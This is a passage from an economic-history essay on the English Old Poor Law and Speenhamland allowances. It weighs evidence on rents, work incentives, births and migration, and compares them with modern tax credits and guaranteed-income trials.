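Clark and Page have changed their minds about who gained. Their 2000 draft covered 268 parishes in seven counties and found that rents rose by about £0.80 for each £1 cut from relief with controls, and by £1.41 without. In that draft they described relief as mainly a transfer from landowners to the poor, and expected to reject both Boyer and the royal commission. They also wondered why the towns, which had gained political power in 1832, would support a reform that mostly benefited rural landowners. With eight times as many parishes, they reached a conclusion closer to Boyer's. The margins of error on the two estimates overlap, so the evidence for a wage subsidy over a simple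 transfer is moderate at best. The evidence is stronger against the commission's claim that relief cost landowners much more than the amount of the tax, at least if the controls are right.

### What happened to population

If relief had raised rural incomes above what farmers would otherwise have had to pay, cutting it should have driven people away. Clark and Page tested this using population growth in 6,948 mainly rural parishes between 1831 and 1841. Growth averaged about 8 per cent, much less than in England as a whole, so many people were already leaving.

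Parishes with the largest cuts, of £0.50 a head or more, grew faster, by 12 per cent. Clark and Page attribute this to local jobs, which both attracted people and reduced the need for relief. The association disappeared when they used the cut predicted from earlier spending. Their best estimate is that a cut worth 5 per cent of labourers' wage income, about twice the average, reduced a parish's population by 0.7 per cent over the decade. The standard errors are small, so this result is far more precise than the one on rents.

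Boyer's and Blaug's accounts can both explain why people stayed. In Boyer's, farmers gave them more winter work in place of relief, while in Blaug's, relief had mainly supported people too old or ill to leave. The test is strong evidence against the idea that relief had kept a large surplus of labourers in the countryside, but it does not show who paid to support the people who stayed afterwards.

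Wages after the reform are also hard to interpret. The commissioners had predicted that ending allowances would "induce the capitalist to give better wages", but Engels wrote ten years later that wages had not risen. Boyer concludes in another chapter of his book, "The New Poor Law and the Agricultural Labor Market, 1834–1850", that ending outdoor relief did not improve labourers' living standards. These findings are consistent with allowances having subsidised wages. If farmers replaced relief by employing men for more weeks in winter, a labourer's yearly earnings could have risen while his weekly wage stayed the same, but his total income would have been no higher because he had lost the relief.

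### Why southern towns spent more too

Clark and Page agree with Boyer that relief probably subsidised employers, but they reject his explanation of why the south spent so much more than the north. If grain farmers had shaped relief to suit themselves, this difference should have been much smaller in towns, where farmers had little influence. The table gives annual relief per head, in shillings, for 1829–33. Fewer than two in ten men in the urban parishes worked in farming, compared with more than eight in ten in the rural parishes.

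| Region | Most urban parishes | Most rural parishes |
|---|---|---|
| South-east | 15.6 | 23.6 |
| Midlands | 13.6 | 18.0 |
| North | 5.0 | 15.4 |
| South-west | 7.0 | 13.0 |

Towns in the south-west spent only 2s. a head more than northern towns, but towns in the south-east spent about three times as much. The gap between town and country was also wider in the north than in the south-east, although Boyer's model implies that grain farmers should have made it widest in the south-east.

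In a separate analysis of 787 parishes, Clark and Page found that a parish's region explained more of the variation in relief than its wages or farming did. Raising the annual farm wage from the lowest level, £19, to the highest, £46, reduced relief by only £0.27 a head. They concluded that regions had different "tastes" for providing welfare, which is close to Steven King's view that north and south had different welfare cultures.

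This is good evidence that layoffs by grain farmers were not the whole reason for high southern spending, but weaker evidence that the layoffs did not happen. South-eastern towns may have had more poor people than the booming textile towns of the north. The analysis also used the share of arable land in the whole county, so it could not show whether a grain parish spent more than a livestock parish a few miles away. Boyer's own study of southern parishes did find a link between spending and the crops they grew. Farmers in a region with generous customs could still have taken advantage of them.

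### Where the revisionists disagree

Most historians who reject the 1834 report agree that relief did not ruin the countryside, but they disagree about whom it helped. Blaug argues that it mainly added to the incomes of people who needed it. Boyer argues that much of the money for able-bodied men replaced wages that farmers would otherwise have had to pay. Clark and Page's estimate supports Boyer, because if farmers had to raise pay when relief fell, they had been getting part of its benefit. Block and Somers doubt that employers gained from relief by paying lower wages, partly because they doubt that the bread scale was common enough to set wages across the countryside.

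They disagree partly because they have different payments in mind. Employers could capture relief only if it went to people who might work for them. At Todenham in Gloucestershire, which Clark and Page use as an example, the payments listed in 1832–33 totalled £3 19s. Eight working labourers with four or more children received 14s. 8d. of this between them, less than a fifth. The rest went to old men, widows and children, and to three families whose circumstances the list does not explain. Clark and Page's estimate concerns the relief that parishes cut after 1834, which was probably the part most closely tied to work. Employers could have captured most of that money while most relief still went to people in need.

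Employers could gain without reducing labourers' incomes. In Boyer's model, their gain comes from other ratepayers, and in the long run landlords receive much of it through higher rents. A labourer who lived on wages for part of the year and on relief for the rest was no poorer than one who earned the same total in wages, though he had to ask the overseer for the relief.

### Wage subsidies today

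Governments began to supplement low wages again in the late twentieth century. Britain introduced Family Income Supplement in 1971, replaced it with Family Credit in 1988, and later adopted the more generous Working Families' Tax Credit. Wilkinson warned in 2001 that these credits might repeat the process the Hammonds had described. If the credits lowered wages, workers who did not qualify would lose pay or jobs, more people would need support, and the cost would grow.

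In standard economic theory, a wage subsidy lowers wages by drawing more people into work. Suppose the supply of labour grows by *S* per cent when take-home pay rises by 1 per cent, and employers hire *D* per cent fewer people when wages rise by 1 per cent. If every worker in the market receives the subsidy, employers gain about S / (S + D) of it through lower wages. Their share is half if *S* and *D* are both 0.5, but only a sixth if *S* is 0.1 and *D* is still 0.5, because fewer extra people compete for the jobs.

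Most of the research concerns the US earned income tax credit, which adds to the incomes of low-paid workers, mainly parents. In *Is the EITC as Good as an NIT?* (2010), Jesse Rothstein simulated the credit's effects and estimated that each dollar spent on it raised workers' incomes by only $0.73, because more single mothers took jobs and wages fell, including for workers who could not claim it. In *Who Benefits from the Earned Income Tax Credit?* (2010), Andrew Leigh compared US states that added different amounts to the federal credit. A 10 per cent more generous credit was associated with hourly wages 5 per cent lower for people who had not finished high school and 2 per cent lower for those with only a high school diploma.

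These estimates rely on the credit having drawn many people into work. Henrik Kleven's *The EITC and the Extensive Margin* (2019) questioned this, finding that only the 1993 expansion coincided with a clear rise in employment. Welfare reform and a strong economy were also moving mothers into jobs at that time. If Kleven is right, the credit lowered wages less by drawing people into work than Rothstein assumed.

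Unlike the American credit, which initially grows as a person earns more, the bread scale gave people a reason to work less. That would have made labour scarcer and tended to raise wages. Rothstein finds the same effect for a negative income tax, a payment that shrinks as earnings rise and goes to people whether or not they work. In his simulation, each dollar spent that way raised workers' incomes by $1.39, because employers had to pay more. A farmer could still have cut the pay of a man whose family income the parish guaranteed, even if no more people were looking for work. Modern estimates of who gains from tax credits are therefore a poor guide to how much Speenhamland affected wages.

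National funding also changes employers' incentives. A grain farmer who passed part of his wage bill to the parish still paid most of it through a higher poor rate. An employer whose workers claim a tax credit pays a tiny fraction of its cost through his own taxes. In the worked example, *s* would be close to zero, so he would save almost all of any pay the government replaced.

A minimum wage limits this gain. An employer already paying the legal minimum cannot respond to a more generous credit by cutting hourly pay, so the worker keeps more of the credit. The minimum wage also interrupts the process Wilkinson feared, because competition from workers who receive the credit cannot push other workers' pay below the legal rate. People paid somewhat more than the minimum are less protected, since their wages can still fall towards it. Employers may also reduce hours or jobs instead.

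Whitbread's bill of 1795 would have set a similar minimum for day wages, preventing farmers from using allowances to pay less than the legal rate. It would have done little about the practice Boyer describes, because a farmer could have paid the minimum for every day he hired a man and still left him to rely on parish relief from November to March.

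## Whether allowances discouraged work

Relief changed how much a labourer gained by working, as well as how much his family had to live on. The royal commission's case that allowances discouraged work was strongest where the parish guaranteed a family more than the father could earn. The allowance fell by a penny for every extra penny he earned, so longer hours, harder work or a slightly better job added nothing to such a family's income.

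### A week's work at Stradbroke

The guarantee was far above a full week's wage at Stradbroke in Suffolk and well below it at Ash in Kent. The table shows the weekly income of a family with three children in each place, assuming the parish raised the family's income to the guarantee without asking why the father had worked less.

| Days worked | Earnings at Stradbroke | Parish payment at Stradbroke | Family income at Stradbroke | Family income at Ash |
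|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 12s. 3d. | 12s. 3d. | 9s. |
| 2 | 2s. 8d. | 9s. 7d. | 12s. 3d. | 9s. |
| 4 | 5s. 4d. | 6s. 11d. | 12s. 3d. | 9s. 6d. |
| 6 | 8s. | 4s. 3d. | 12s. 3d. | 14s. 3d. |

The Stradbroke father would have had to work more than nine days a week before his family's income rose. At Ash, the family kept the full 2s. 4½d. that the father earned on each of the fifth and sixth days. But because he lost 9s. of relief, a full week's work left the family only 5s. 3d. better off than no work at all.

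The taper also weakened employers' control over their workers. Clark and Page point out that a worker in Stradbroke's position had little to fear from dismissal. If he worked carelessly and lost his job, the parish owed his family the same 12s. 3d.

### How many families faced the full taper

Clark and Page found that the guarantee for a family with three young children at least matched the father's wage in 81 parishes, or 31 per cent of those they could check. Where the two sums were equal, he received nothing on top of his pay, and they estimate that roughly a quarter of parishes would have supplemented his winter wage. Across 337 parishes, the guarantee for a family of this size ranged from 5.6s. to 13.8s. a week.

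All these figures come from parishes that chose to answer the royal commission, so the true share could be higher or lower. They also cover only one kind of family. Todenham in Gloucestershire set a family's weekly needs at 1s. 3d. a head plus 2s. 6d. for the couple, so a couple needed 6s. 3d. with one child, 8s. 9d. with three and 10s. with four. Every working labourer on the parish's list had at least four children. A Todenham labourer would probably have faced the taper from the birth of his fourth child until his eldest began to earn. Unmarried labourers there did not face it while they had work.

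The eight Todenham labourers received an average of 1s. 10d. a week each. Blaug thought payments of about this size were too small to change anyone's behaviour, but they could still discourage work, because a man whose wage is 1s. 10d. short of the guarantee keeps none of the next 1s. 10d. he earns. The size of the payment determines how much more he must earn before he gains anything. At Todenham this was little more than one extra day's pay, whereas at Stradbroke it was more than three.

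Clark estimated how much relief varied among 31 parishes in Bedfordshire, Berkshire, Buckinghamshire and Cambridgeshire by dividing total relief spending by the cost of supporting one person. Spending was enough to support the equivalent of 18 per cent of the population, with a range from 7 to 46 per cent across parishes. He argues that the lowest-spending parishes can have supported only the old, the infirm and orphans, so relief there could hardly have discouraged work. A parish supporting the equivalent of 46 per cent must have been paying working-age men too.

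The full taper was common enough to matter in the south, but it applied in a minority of parishes and mainly to fathers of several young children. It could have made those men work less, but it cannot explain a general decline in farm labourers' work habits, because most labourers kept what they earned.

### Two kinds of subsidy

Before 1834, critics of relief wrote almost entirely about its disincentives to work. Boyer (2009) remarks in *The Old Poor Law in Historical Perspective* that they did not ask why parishes had adopted outdoor relief for able-bodied men or had kept it for more than forty years. They also claimed both that relief made labourers idle and that it lowered their wages, which are hard to reconcile.

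In *New perspectives on the old poor law* (1973), the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey distinguished income subsidies, which go to families because their income is low, from wage subsidies, which go to workers for each day they work. McCloskey classed the allowances as income subsidies.

Suppose a labourer can work up to six days a week at a wage *w* per day, and weighs each day's pay against a day of rest. A wage subsidy of *s* per day raises his gain from an extra day's work from *w* to *w* + *s*, which gives him more reason to work. It also makes him better off, and people with more money often choose more free time. For a very poor man the first effect will probably be stronger. If relief instead tops up his earnings to a guaranteed income *G*, he gains nothing from an extra day as long as his earnings stay below *G*. He also has more money, so both effects encourage him to work less.

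These choices also affect the wage that farmers pay, which rises when men offer fewer days and falls when they offer more.

| Payment | What the family gains from an extra day's work | Days offered | Wage paid by farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed income, as in a bread scale | Nothing, until earnings pass the guarantee | Fewer | Higher |
| Fixed child allowance | The full wage | Slightly fewer | Slightly higher |
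| Wage subsidy | The wage plus the subsidy | Probably more | Lower |

On this reasoning, a single payment should not have caused both idleness and low wages, so critics could blame it for only one. Coppola Comment's *An Experiment with Basic Income* (2019) uses McCloskey's point against Ricardo and blames the roundsman system for low pay. That explanation is plausible, because the parish paid part of a roundsman's wage only when someone hired him, which made the payment a wage subsidy. The article also says that Speenhamland relief did not taper off as wages rose, which is true of a fixed child allowance but false of the bread scale. This difference determined how strongly each form of relief discouraged work.

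McCloskey's argument is weaker against the 1834 report than against the simple claim that relief lowered pay. Senior and Chadwick claimed that allowances made men careless, and if men work less hard, labour can be expensive even when weekly wages are low. The prediction that wages rise also assumes that farmers wanted all the labour on offer. In a Suffolk village in January, there were more men than jobs, so a few fathers could have stopped looking for work without raising anyone's wage. The argument therefore shows that the critics had not thought through how relief affected the labour market, but it is not evidence of how many days men worked.

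### Overseers and made-up work

The table for Stradbroke assumes that a man could stay at home and collect the difference, which would have been hard in most villages. According to Clark, just over 1,900 of England's 15,535 parishes had fewer than 100 inhabitants in 1831, and another 4,774 had between 100 and 300. Clark thinks an overseer could supervise the poor quite effectively in parishes that small. Block and Somers argue that parish officers knew which farms were hiring and which were laying men off, and readily refused relief to people they suspected of shirking. They see no reason to expect much loss of work if most of the growth in spending was winter pay for men who had no work, and that pay stopped when farms began hiring.

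Magistrates could undermine this control by overruling the overseer and ordering relief. The overseer of Wellesbourne Mountford in Warwickshire complained that magistrates gave each family 2s. a head, and "consequently character is not considered". Supervision also sometimes failed, as when the young men at Eastbourne refused threshing work.

An overseer could find out whether a man had turned down a job, but he could not easily tell how hard the man worked once he had it. Supervision was therefore better at stopping men from refusing work than from slacking in the fields. The main evidence on effort comes from employers, and many of their complaints were about roundsmen and other men on made-up work. Stephen Cadby of Westbury in Wiltshire, for instance, objected to "the spirit of laziness and insubordination that it creates", and said such men were sure of their money however they behaved.

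Block and Somers attribute this behaviour to the work itself. A man on a job that the parish had invented could not expect promotion or a permanent place, and he had little reason to fear the sack because the parish would have to support him anyway. They add that the sight of roundsmen should have made men in regular work more anxious to keep their jobs. That is a guess, and a man at Stradbroke with three children had no financial reason to share the anxiety. But the rest of the argument fits what Cadby described. Learning what an allowance did to a ploughman in steady employment would require comparing him with a ploughman on the same farm who received none, and nobody recorded such comparisons.

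### Wheat, men and wages from 1790 to 1834

If allowances had demoralised the farm workforce, output should have suffered. Block and Somers gathered the available estimates, which run strongly the other way.

| Measure | Estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat output, 1811–34 | Fairlie | More than doubled |
| Wheat acreage, 1801–36 | Holderness | From 2.45 to 3.4 million acres, up 39% |
| Wheat yield per acre, 1790–1830 | Holderness | Up 33% |
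| Wheat yield per acre, 1801–31 | Overton | Up 15% |
| Men working in agriculture, 1811–31 | Wrigley | From 910,000 to 981,000, up 8% |

Output grew much faster than the number of men, so Block and Somers conclude that output per worker must have risen. But the estimates do not agree well. Multiplying the growth in acreage by either estimate of yields gives a rise in output of roughly 60 to 85 per cent, well short of a doubling. Fairlie's figures fluctuated sharply before 1811, and that year falls in the run of bad harvests that led to the crisis of 1812, so starting from it would exaggerate any later growth. Even the lower figure comfortably exceeds the growth in the workforce.

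Farmers grew more wheat partly by ploughing land that had produced something else, though, so a rise in wheat per man can overstate the rise in total output per man. Clark, who has been sceptical of claims for an agricultural revolution in these decades, thinks labour productivity was constant or rose slightly, while Overton finds a substantial rise over 1800–50. The number of workers is even less certain. The first census was in 1801, the early censuses did not record employment reliably, and Block and Somers call the figures for the south-eastern counties between 1801 and 1831 "little more than guesswork". Counts of men also don't show how many weeks each man worked, and winter unemployment was growing.

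Historians who believed that productivity had collapsed often inferred this from wages, assuming that farmers paid men roughly what their work was worth. The wage index that the statistician A. L. Bowley compiled at the end of the nineteenth century stood at 53 in 1790, 105 in 1812, 72 in 1824 and 79 in 1834. Studies of five Midland counties and of a large Essex farm show a similar pattern. K. D. M. Snell, using the yearly wages of farm servants, found a steady fall from the 1820s in some southern counties, but most of his series also match Bowley's. Wages rose and fell with the price of grain, so they are very weak evidence of how hard anyone worked.

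These figures can rule out a collapse, but they cannot rule out that fathers under a full taper worked a tenth less than they otherwise would have, because better seed, more land under wheat or threshing machines would hide such a loss in the national total. Clark and Page's study of rents before and after 1834 is a closer test because it compares parishes, and it found no sign that labourers became more productive where relief fell most.

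### What cash trials add

Modern researchers can choose recipients by lot and compare their work with that of people who received little or nothing, which nobody did in 1832. The first large trials of this kind were the negative income tax experiments, four in the United States and one in Manitoba, Canada, which ran mainly in the 1970s. Like the bread scale, they reduced payments as earnings rose, but more gradually, usually by 30 to 70 cents for each extra dollar earned.

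Recipients in North America's basic income experiments worked less than the comparison groups. The usual summary is that husbands cut their work by about two full-time weeks a year, and wives and single mothers by about three. Some recipients also under-reported their earnings to keep their payments, much as employers at Southwell had certified false wages for their men, and this made the drop in work look larger than it was. *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments* (Dolan, 2026) describes a re-analysis based on newly digitised archives that challenges the accepted findings on working hours and divorce, so these averages are provisional.

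In the largest recent American trial, payments did not fall as earnings rose. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues studied it in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). The non-profit research group OpenResearch ran the programme in two states, giving 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and 2,000 others $50 a month. According to Pathways to Work, a US government review of evidence that rates the study highly, 58 per cent of participants had jobs and 57 per cent were parents.

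Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, or between one and three full-time weeks a year, close to the figure for husbands in the 1970s. Their income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower and their labour market participation 2.0 percentage points lower in the first version of the results, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024). In the revised version, Vivalt and colleagues put the loss of income at about $2,000. Recipients were paid $11,400 a year more than the control group, so their other income was about 18 cents lower for each extra dollar they received. The researchers found no sign that other productive activity, such as study, made up for the lost work.

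This is good evidence that money without conditions reduces work somewhat among low-paid Americans. It measures only the effect of having more money, because recipients kept all the pay from any extra day they worked. A Stradbroke father kept none of his, so the same trial using a bread scale would presumably have reduced work further. On the other hand, no overseer supervised the people in the trial, and no one could stop their payments for turning down a job.

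Smaller American pilots have had more encouraging results. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 that assigned people at random and published employment results, the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Only four of those 30 had 500 or more recipients.

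In a trial with 300 recipients and a comparison group of 300, about half of them in work, chance alone can shift the measured difference in employment by about eight percentage points either way. Atlanta's pilot paid $500 a month to 300 residents. Mureithi (2026), writing for an organisation that promotes basic income, reports in *Can political leadership help move guaranteed income from temporary pilots* that employment did not change, and concludes that this challenges the belief that cash discourages work. But a pilot of that size could have missed a fall twice as large as the one OpenResearch first reported. OpenResearch's larger trial deserves more weight than its place in a list of thirty suggests.

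Results from poor countries differ again. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, reproduces a summary of a meta-analysis of 115 studies, covering 72 unconditional cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries. On average, recipients worked more, ate better and owned more assets. English labourers of 1795, who spent most of their income on food, resembled these recipients more than they resembled low-paid Americans, so Blaug's suggestion that relief made hungry men better workers has some modern support. But many people in poor countries work for themselves and can put a payment into seed, tools or stock. A Suffolk labourer hired by the day had no business to invest in, and he might lose his claim to relief if he bought a pig or a cow. Most of the cash programmes also had no taper like Stradbroke's.

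Every one of these trials was temporary, so their results may overstate or understate how much a permanent payment would discourage work. Someone who expects $1,000 a month for three years may take the chance to work less while it lasts, which exaggerates the effect of a permanent payment. Others may keep a job they would leave if the money were certain for life, because they will need the job in year four. A young person is unlikely to choose a trade because of a three-year payment, whereas a Berkshire boy born in 1795 could have grown up, married and raised a family under allowances. Researchers are only beginning to follow people after the money stops. The UBI piloters network's newsletter, *UBI Piloters Network* (2026), reported a randomised study of recipients' finances 18 months after a programme ended, and said that whether the gains last is still largely unknown.

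Nearly all of these trials also paid only a few hundred people scattered through a large labour market. If those people work two hours less a week, employers hardly notice and wages don't change. The trial then measures how much labour people offer, but not how the market responds when everyone can claim, which is the subject of McCloskey's reasoning. The Manitoba experiment came closest to showing that response because it opened its payments to a whole town, Dauphin, but the money still came from government and not from local employers. In a grain parish, the farmers knew which men the parish would support, sat in the vestry that set the payments, and could lay those men off in November. An employer in Texas or Illinois seldom knew which of his workers had an extra $1,000 a month.

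## Whether allowances raised births and kept people in the countryside

In much of the rural south-east, a labourer with four young children could draw a weekly allowance if he belonged to the parish that paid it. Malthus expected these allowances to encourage early marriage. Other critics thought they kept labourers in villages with too little work. If either effect was large, relief would have added to the surplus of farm workers over a generation, even if the men who received it worked as hard as before.

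### What a child allowance was worth

Boyer (1989), in *Malthus Was Right After All*, calculated that each child who qualified for an allowance added about 14 per cent to a farm labourer's income. South-eastern parishes usually paid 1s. 6d. a week for the child who made the family eligible and for each later one, and a labourer earned about £28 a year in 1832. The Speenhamland scale had allowed the same weekly sum for one dependant when the gallon loaf cost a shilling. The allowance reduced the cost of raising a child but hardly made it profitable.

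Payments usually stopped when the eldest child reached 10 or 12, so the family size at which they began mattered a great deal. The table assumes an age limit of 10 and births two and a half years apart, and it counts later payments at slightly less than face value because people prefer money sooner. The last two columns give Boyer's estimates of how much higher the birth rate was than in parishes without allowances.

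| Child with whom payments began | Share of south-eastern parishes with allowances, 1832 | Value when that child was born | Extra births, main estimate | Extra births, simpler estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 36% | £17 14s. | 25% | 13% |
| Fourth | 43% | £9 8s. | 17% | 11% |
| Fifth or later | 21% | Nothing | 17% | 9% |

### Comparing parishes

Early studies compared counties and reached conflicting results. *Malthus, the Poor Law, and Population in Early Nineteenth-Century England* (Huzel, 1969) objected that parishes, not counties, set relief policy, and that earlier writers had sorted counties into two groups somewhat arbitrarily. These studies had also ignored everything else that affects births.

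Huzel's *The Demographic Impact of the Old Poor Law* (1980), as described by Boyer, used parish figures in three tests. The first followed 22 parishes that had abolished allowances. In most of them, birth and marriage rates rose afterwards and fewer infants died. The second compared 11 Kent parishes that both supplemented wages and paid child allowances with 18 that did neither. The third sorted 49 Kent parishes into five groups by their policy on child allowances. Allowances were not associated with significantly more births or marriages in any of the tests. If anything, parishes that paid them had fewer of both, and Huzel concluded that Malthus's claim should "be turned on its head".

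Boyer thought Huzel had left out an important influence, labourers' income. A parish might have stopped paying allowances because wages had risen or food had become cheaper, which would also have led couples to marry sooner. The Kent comparisons have a similar weakness, because poorer parishes tended to have more generous allowances and poverty itself lowered births. Boyer estimated that a parish where labourers earned 20 per cent less would have had about 9 per cent fewer births, which could hide much of any effect of the allowances.

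Boyer's study used the same unpublished census returns as Huzel for births and infant deaths. He covered 214 parishes in 12 south-eastern counties and measured births per 100 families in 1826–30. He used the royal commission's questionnaire to find out whether each parish paid child allowances and at what family size they began. He then used a regression to estimate the effect of allowances on births, holding constant labourers' income, population density, housing, infant deaths, cottage industry and whether labourers had plots of land.

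The main and simpler estimates in the table come from the same parishes but treat errors in the birth count differently. These errors would also distort the infant death rate. Boyer prefers the larger estimates because they allow for the errors. Both sets of estimates show more births where parishes paid allowances, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the method.

In the main estimate, births were also as high where allowances began with the fifth child as where they began with the fourth. Allowances that began with the fifth child were worth little or nothing, so they should have raised births less. Boyer suggests that these parishes may have kept paying until children were older, or that mothers may have shortened breastfeeding and had babies closer together, but he had no data to test either idea. Another possibility is that parishes with allowances had something else in common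 that raised births.

One possible explanation is the age of the families. The 1831 census did not record ages, so Boyer could not calculate births per woman of childbearing age. If allowances persuaded young couples to stay in a village while the number of older households changed little, births per family would rise even if no woman had more children. Boyer showed that young single people seldom formed separate households, so their departure would not have distorted births per family much, but this does not address the effect of married couples who stayed.

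Boyer also asked whether parishes had adopted allowances because they already had many children. He predicted each parish's policy from the share of men working on farms and its distance from London, and found no sign that high births had caused the policy. But his predictions explained only 13 per cent of the variation in policy, so the test could easily have missed such an effect.

His study is better designed than Huzel's because it allows for the effect of poverty on both relief and births. It suggests that allowances probably raised births in the south-east, though an increase of a quarter is much less certain.

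### From parishes to the whole country

Boyer calculated from his main estimates that allowances raised the English birth rate by 14.2 per cent in 1824, when about three-quarters of rural parishes paid them, and by 8.7 per cent in 1832, when about half did. Other researchers put the rise in the birth rate between about 1781 and 1821 at 14.4 or 6.4 per cent. Boyer's model predicts that without allowances the birth rate would have fallen by 6.4 to 9.2 per cent, because the country was becoming more crowded.

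This calculation assumes that allowances had the same effect in Lancashire as in Sussex, and that no parish paid them around 1781. If some already did, allowances explain less of the later rise. The simpler estimates would reduce the national effect to a little over half.

Malthus thought that a shortage of cottages limited how much relief raised births. In 1807 he objected to a bill by Samuel Whitbread, the sponsor of the minimum wage bills, that would have let parishes build cottages for the poor at ratepayers' expense. Boyer's results support Malthus on the effect of housing, since parishes with 10 per cent more families per inhabited house had 2.8 per cent fewer births.

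The early censuses did not record marital status by age, so they could not be used to test Malthus's claim about marriage. The 1851 census did, and Wrigley and Smith (2019) used it in *Malthus and the Poor Law* to compare marriage patterns in counties with many farm labourers and widespread allowances with those elsewhere. They concluded that Malthus was mistaken. This is a serious problem for Boyer's result, because births within marriage had changed little in England for centuries, so allowances could normally have raised the birth rate much only by making marriage earlier or more common.

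But the 1851 census was taken seventeen years after the reform. Women in their early twenties at the time had been small children in 1834, so their marriages are weak evidence about the old system. The comparison also again uses whole counties, which can hide differences between neighbouring parishes.

Local studies suggest that many couples could not have counted on an allowance. According to the University of Cambridge, the historian Samantha Williams found that payments in two Bedfordshire communities between 1760 and 1834 went almost entirely to old people and single mothers. Wrigley and Smith also cite Shave's research on Motcombe in Dorset, where having a large family did not guarantee regular relief. If few families in a parish received allowances, the payments could not have raised its births by a quarter.

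Greif and Iyigun (2013), in *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?*, covered a much longer period, comparing relief funds in 39 English counties at six dates from 1685 to 1815 with population growth in the years that followed. Counties with more relief per head grew more slowly at first but faster later. The estimated turning point falls between 1774 and 1813, depending on the version of the calculation. Greif and Iyigun suggest that, in the earlier years, relief reduced the need for children as a source of support in hard times.

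In 1700, a county whose relief per head was one standard deviation higher (a measure of the usual spread between counties) grew about 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly. Average growth over the whole period was just over 0.5 per cent. For 1815, the paper reports that such a county grew 0.4 points faster, but its printed coefficients imply less than 0.2, and a version based on total relief gives 0.1.

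The turning point is also less exact than these dates suggest. Greif and Iyigun assumed that the effect of relief changed by the same amount every year, so their method would show a gradual shift even if the effect had changed suddenly in 1795. They had to estimate several county populations from figures for earlier and later years. Their result is consistent with Boyer's claim that relief began to raise births around 1800, but population also grows when fewer people die or leave.

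### Why relief might have kept people at home

A labourer who moved to Manchester left a parish where he had a fairly dependable claim to relief for a town where he had none. If he fell ill or lost his job, the town could send him back to his parish of settlement. An allowance also raised his family's income in the village, so a town wage had to be higher to persuade them to move.

Suffolk shows why this effect is hard to measure. Wrigley and Smith cite research finding that, between 1780 and 1834, the county's population grew most slowly in the areas with the highest relief per head. These areas had lost much of their industry in the eighteenth century and had come to depend on large farms with many labourers. Relief may have persuaded some people to stay, but not enough to offset the departures.

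In his 1986 article on migration, Boyer estimated what the economy lost when relief kept labourers from moving. Parish accounts did not separate farm labourers from other recipients, so he calculated the loss three times, assuming that a third, a half or two-thirds of relief went to labourers' families. He thought the true share lay between a third and a half. He used wages in London and Manchester, allowed for differences in living costs and assumed that a London labourer would be out of work for about eight weeks a year.

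A man who stayed in his village still produced something, so the economy lost only the extra amount he would have produced in a town. Boyer estimated the total loss at £377,000 or £546,000 a year, depending on how readily employers were assumed to change their hiring when wages changed. Even the larger loss was about 0.2 per cent of national income, judging by the share of it that relief took at its peak. Output of goods was growing by 2.5 per cent a year in the 1820s, so about a month's growth would have made up the loss.

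Boyer concluded that, at worst, relief slightly reduced national product. If relief only replaced wages, the loss was smaller, because labourers then had no extra reason to stay in the countryside. Clark and Page found that cuts in relief after 1834 barely reduced parish populations, which also suggests a small effect. Many people had other reasons to avoid the towns. According to research that Boyer cites, northern towns in the 1830s and 1840s had to offer 7 to 13 per cent more pay to make up for their unpleasant conditions.

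Even a small national loss could have meant a large loss for some families. A labourer who stayed in Suffolk when he could have earned more in Lancashire lost the difference every year.

### Relief for people who had moved

Taylor (1991), in *A Different Kind of Speenhamland*, argued that relief also helped people migrate. Many parishes sent money to their own people who had moved to industrial towns, a practice historians call non-resident relief. The money could supplement wages or support a family through sickness or unemployment. Taylor called this "Industrial Speenhamland" because rural ratepayers were subsidising the workforce of growing industries. The phrase is loose, since these payments were seldom tied to a bread scale.

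The rules gave everyone involved a reason to accept the arrangement. After 1795 a town could not remove a newcomer who had not asked it for relief, so a migrant in difficulty was safer writing to his home parish for help. The town had a reason not to give him regular relief, because this could count as evidence that he had gained a settlement there, which would make the town responsible for him in future. Occasional help, such as a pair of shoes or money during a short illness, did not carry this risk.

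Sending a family money was often cheaper for the home parish than bringing them back. The historian K. D. M. Snell, whose estimates Taylor uses, found that questioning a person about his settlement could cost as much as 7s. and removing him often cost more than £8. A legal dispute with another parish could cost more than £20. At 2s. a week, £8 would have supported someone in a town for 80 weeks, and he might have found work long before then.

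Migrants applied by letter, and a large number of their letters from 1809 to 1836 survive at Kirkby Lonsdale, a small town in Westmorland in the north-west. Some vestries kept close control of the payments. In 1798 the vestry of Cheriton Bishop in Devon ordered overseers to get its consent before paying anyone living outside the parish. An overseer who paid without consent would bear the cost himself.

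The overseers' accounts for Kirkby Lonsdale list 281 paupers, 47 per cent of whom received relief while living more than ten miles away. Other historians found this non-resident relief across most of Yorkshire's North Riding and often in the West Riding, where one judged that it generally worked "to the benefit of all concerned". Snell found it in industrial villages in the Midlands, in rural districts and in the south, especially around London. Taylor suspected that the northern counties used it most, but thought the question needed more research. No national count exists, and Kirkby Lonsdale may be unusual.

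Greif and Iyigun report that in 1803 more than 16 per cent of the people who received parish relief did not belong to the parish that helped them. Many were probably travellers. Because their relief came from the parish where they were, not from their home parish, the figure does not measure the practice Taylor describes, but it does show that parishes often helped outsiders.

Non-resident relief was unreliable insurance. Some people who wrote to Kirkby Lonsdale received no money, and many parishes elsewhere removed migrants as soon as they asked for help. The letters also cannot show how many people would have stayed at home without the prospect of support. But Taylor's evidence shows that settlement tied people to their villages less firmly than the law suggests, which may be one reason Boyer's estimated loss is so small.

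### Support tied to a place

A migrant could keep his protection if his old parish went on paying him, as Kirkby Lonsdale did, or if his new one took over. The 1834 Act made the second harder by ending the rule that a year's employment gave a person a settlement. In 1846 Parliament barred parishes from removing people who had lived there for five years, which shifted the cost of supporting them to the towns that had gained their labour. Until then, a migrant's security depended on whether his old vestry thought it cheaper to pay him than to bring him home.

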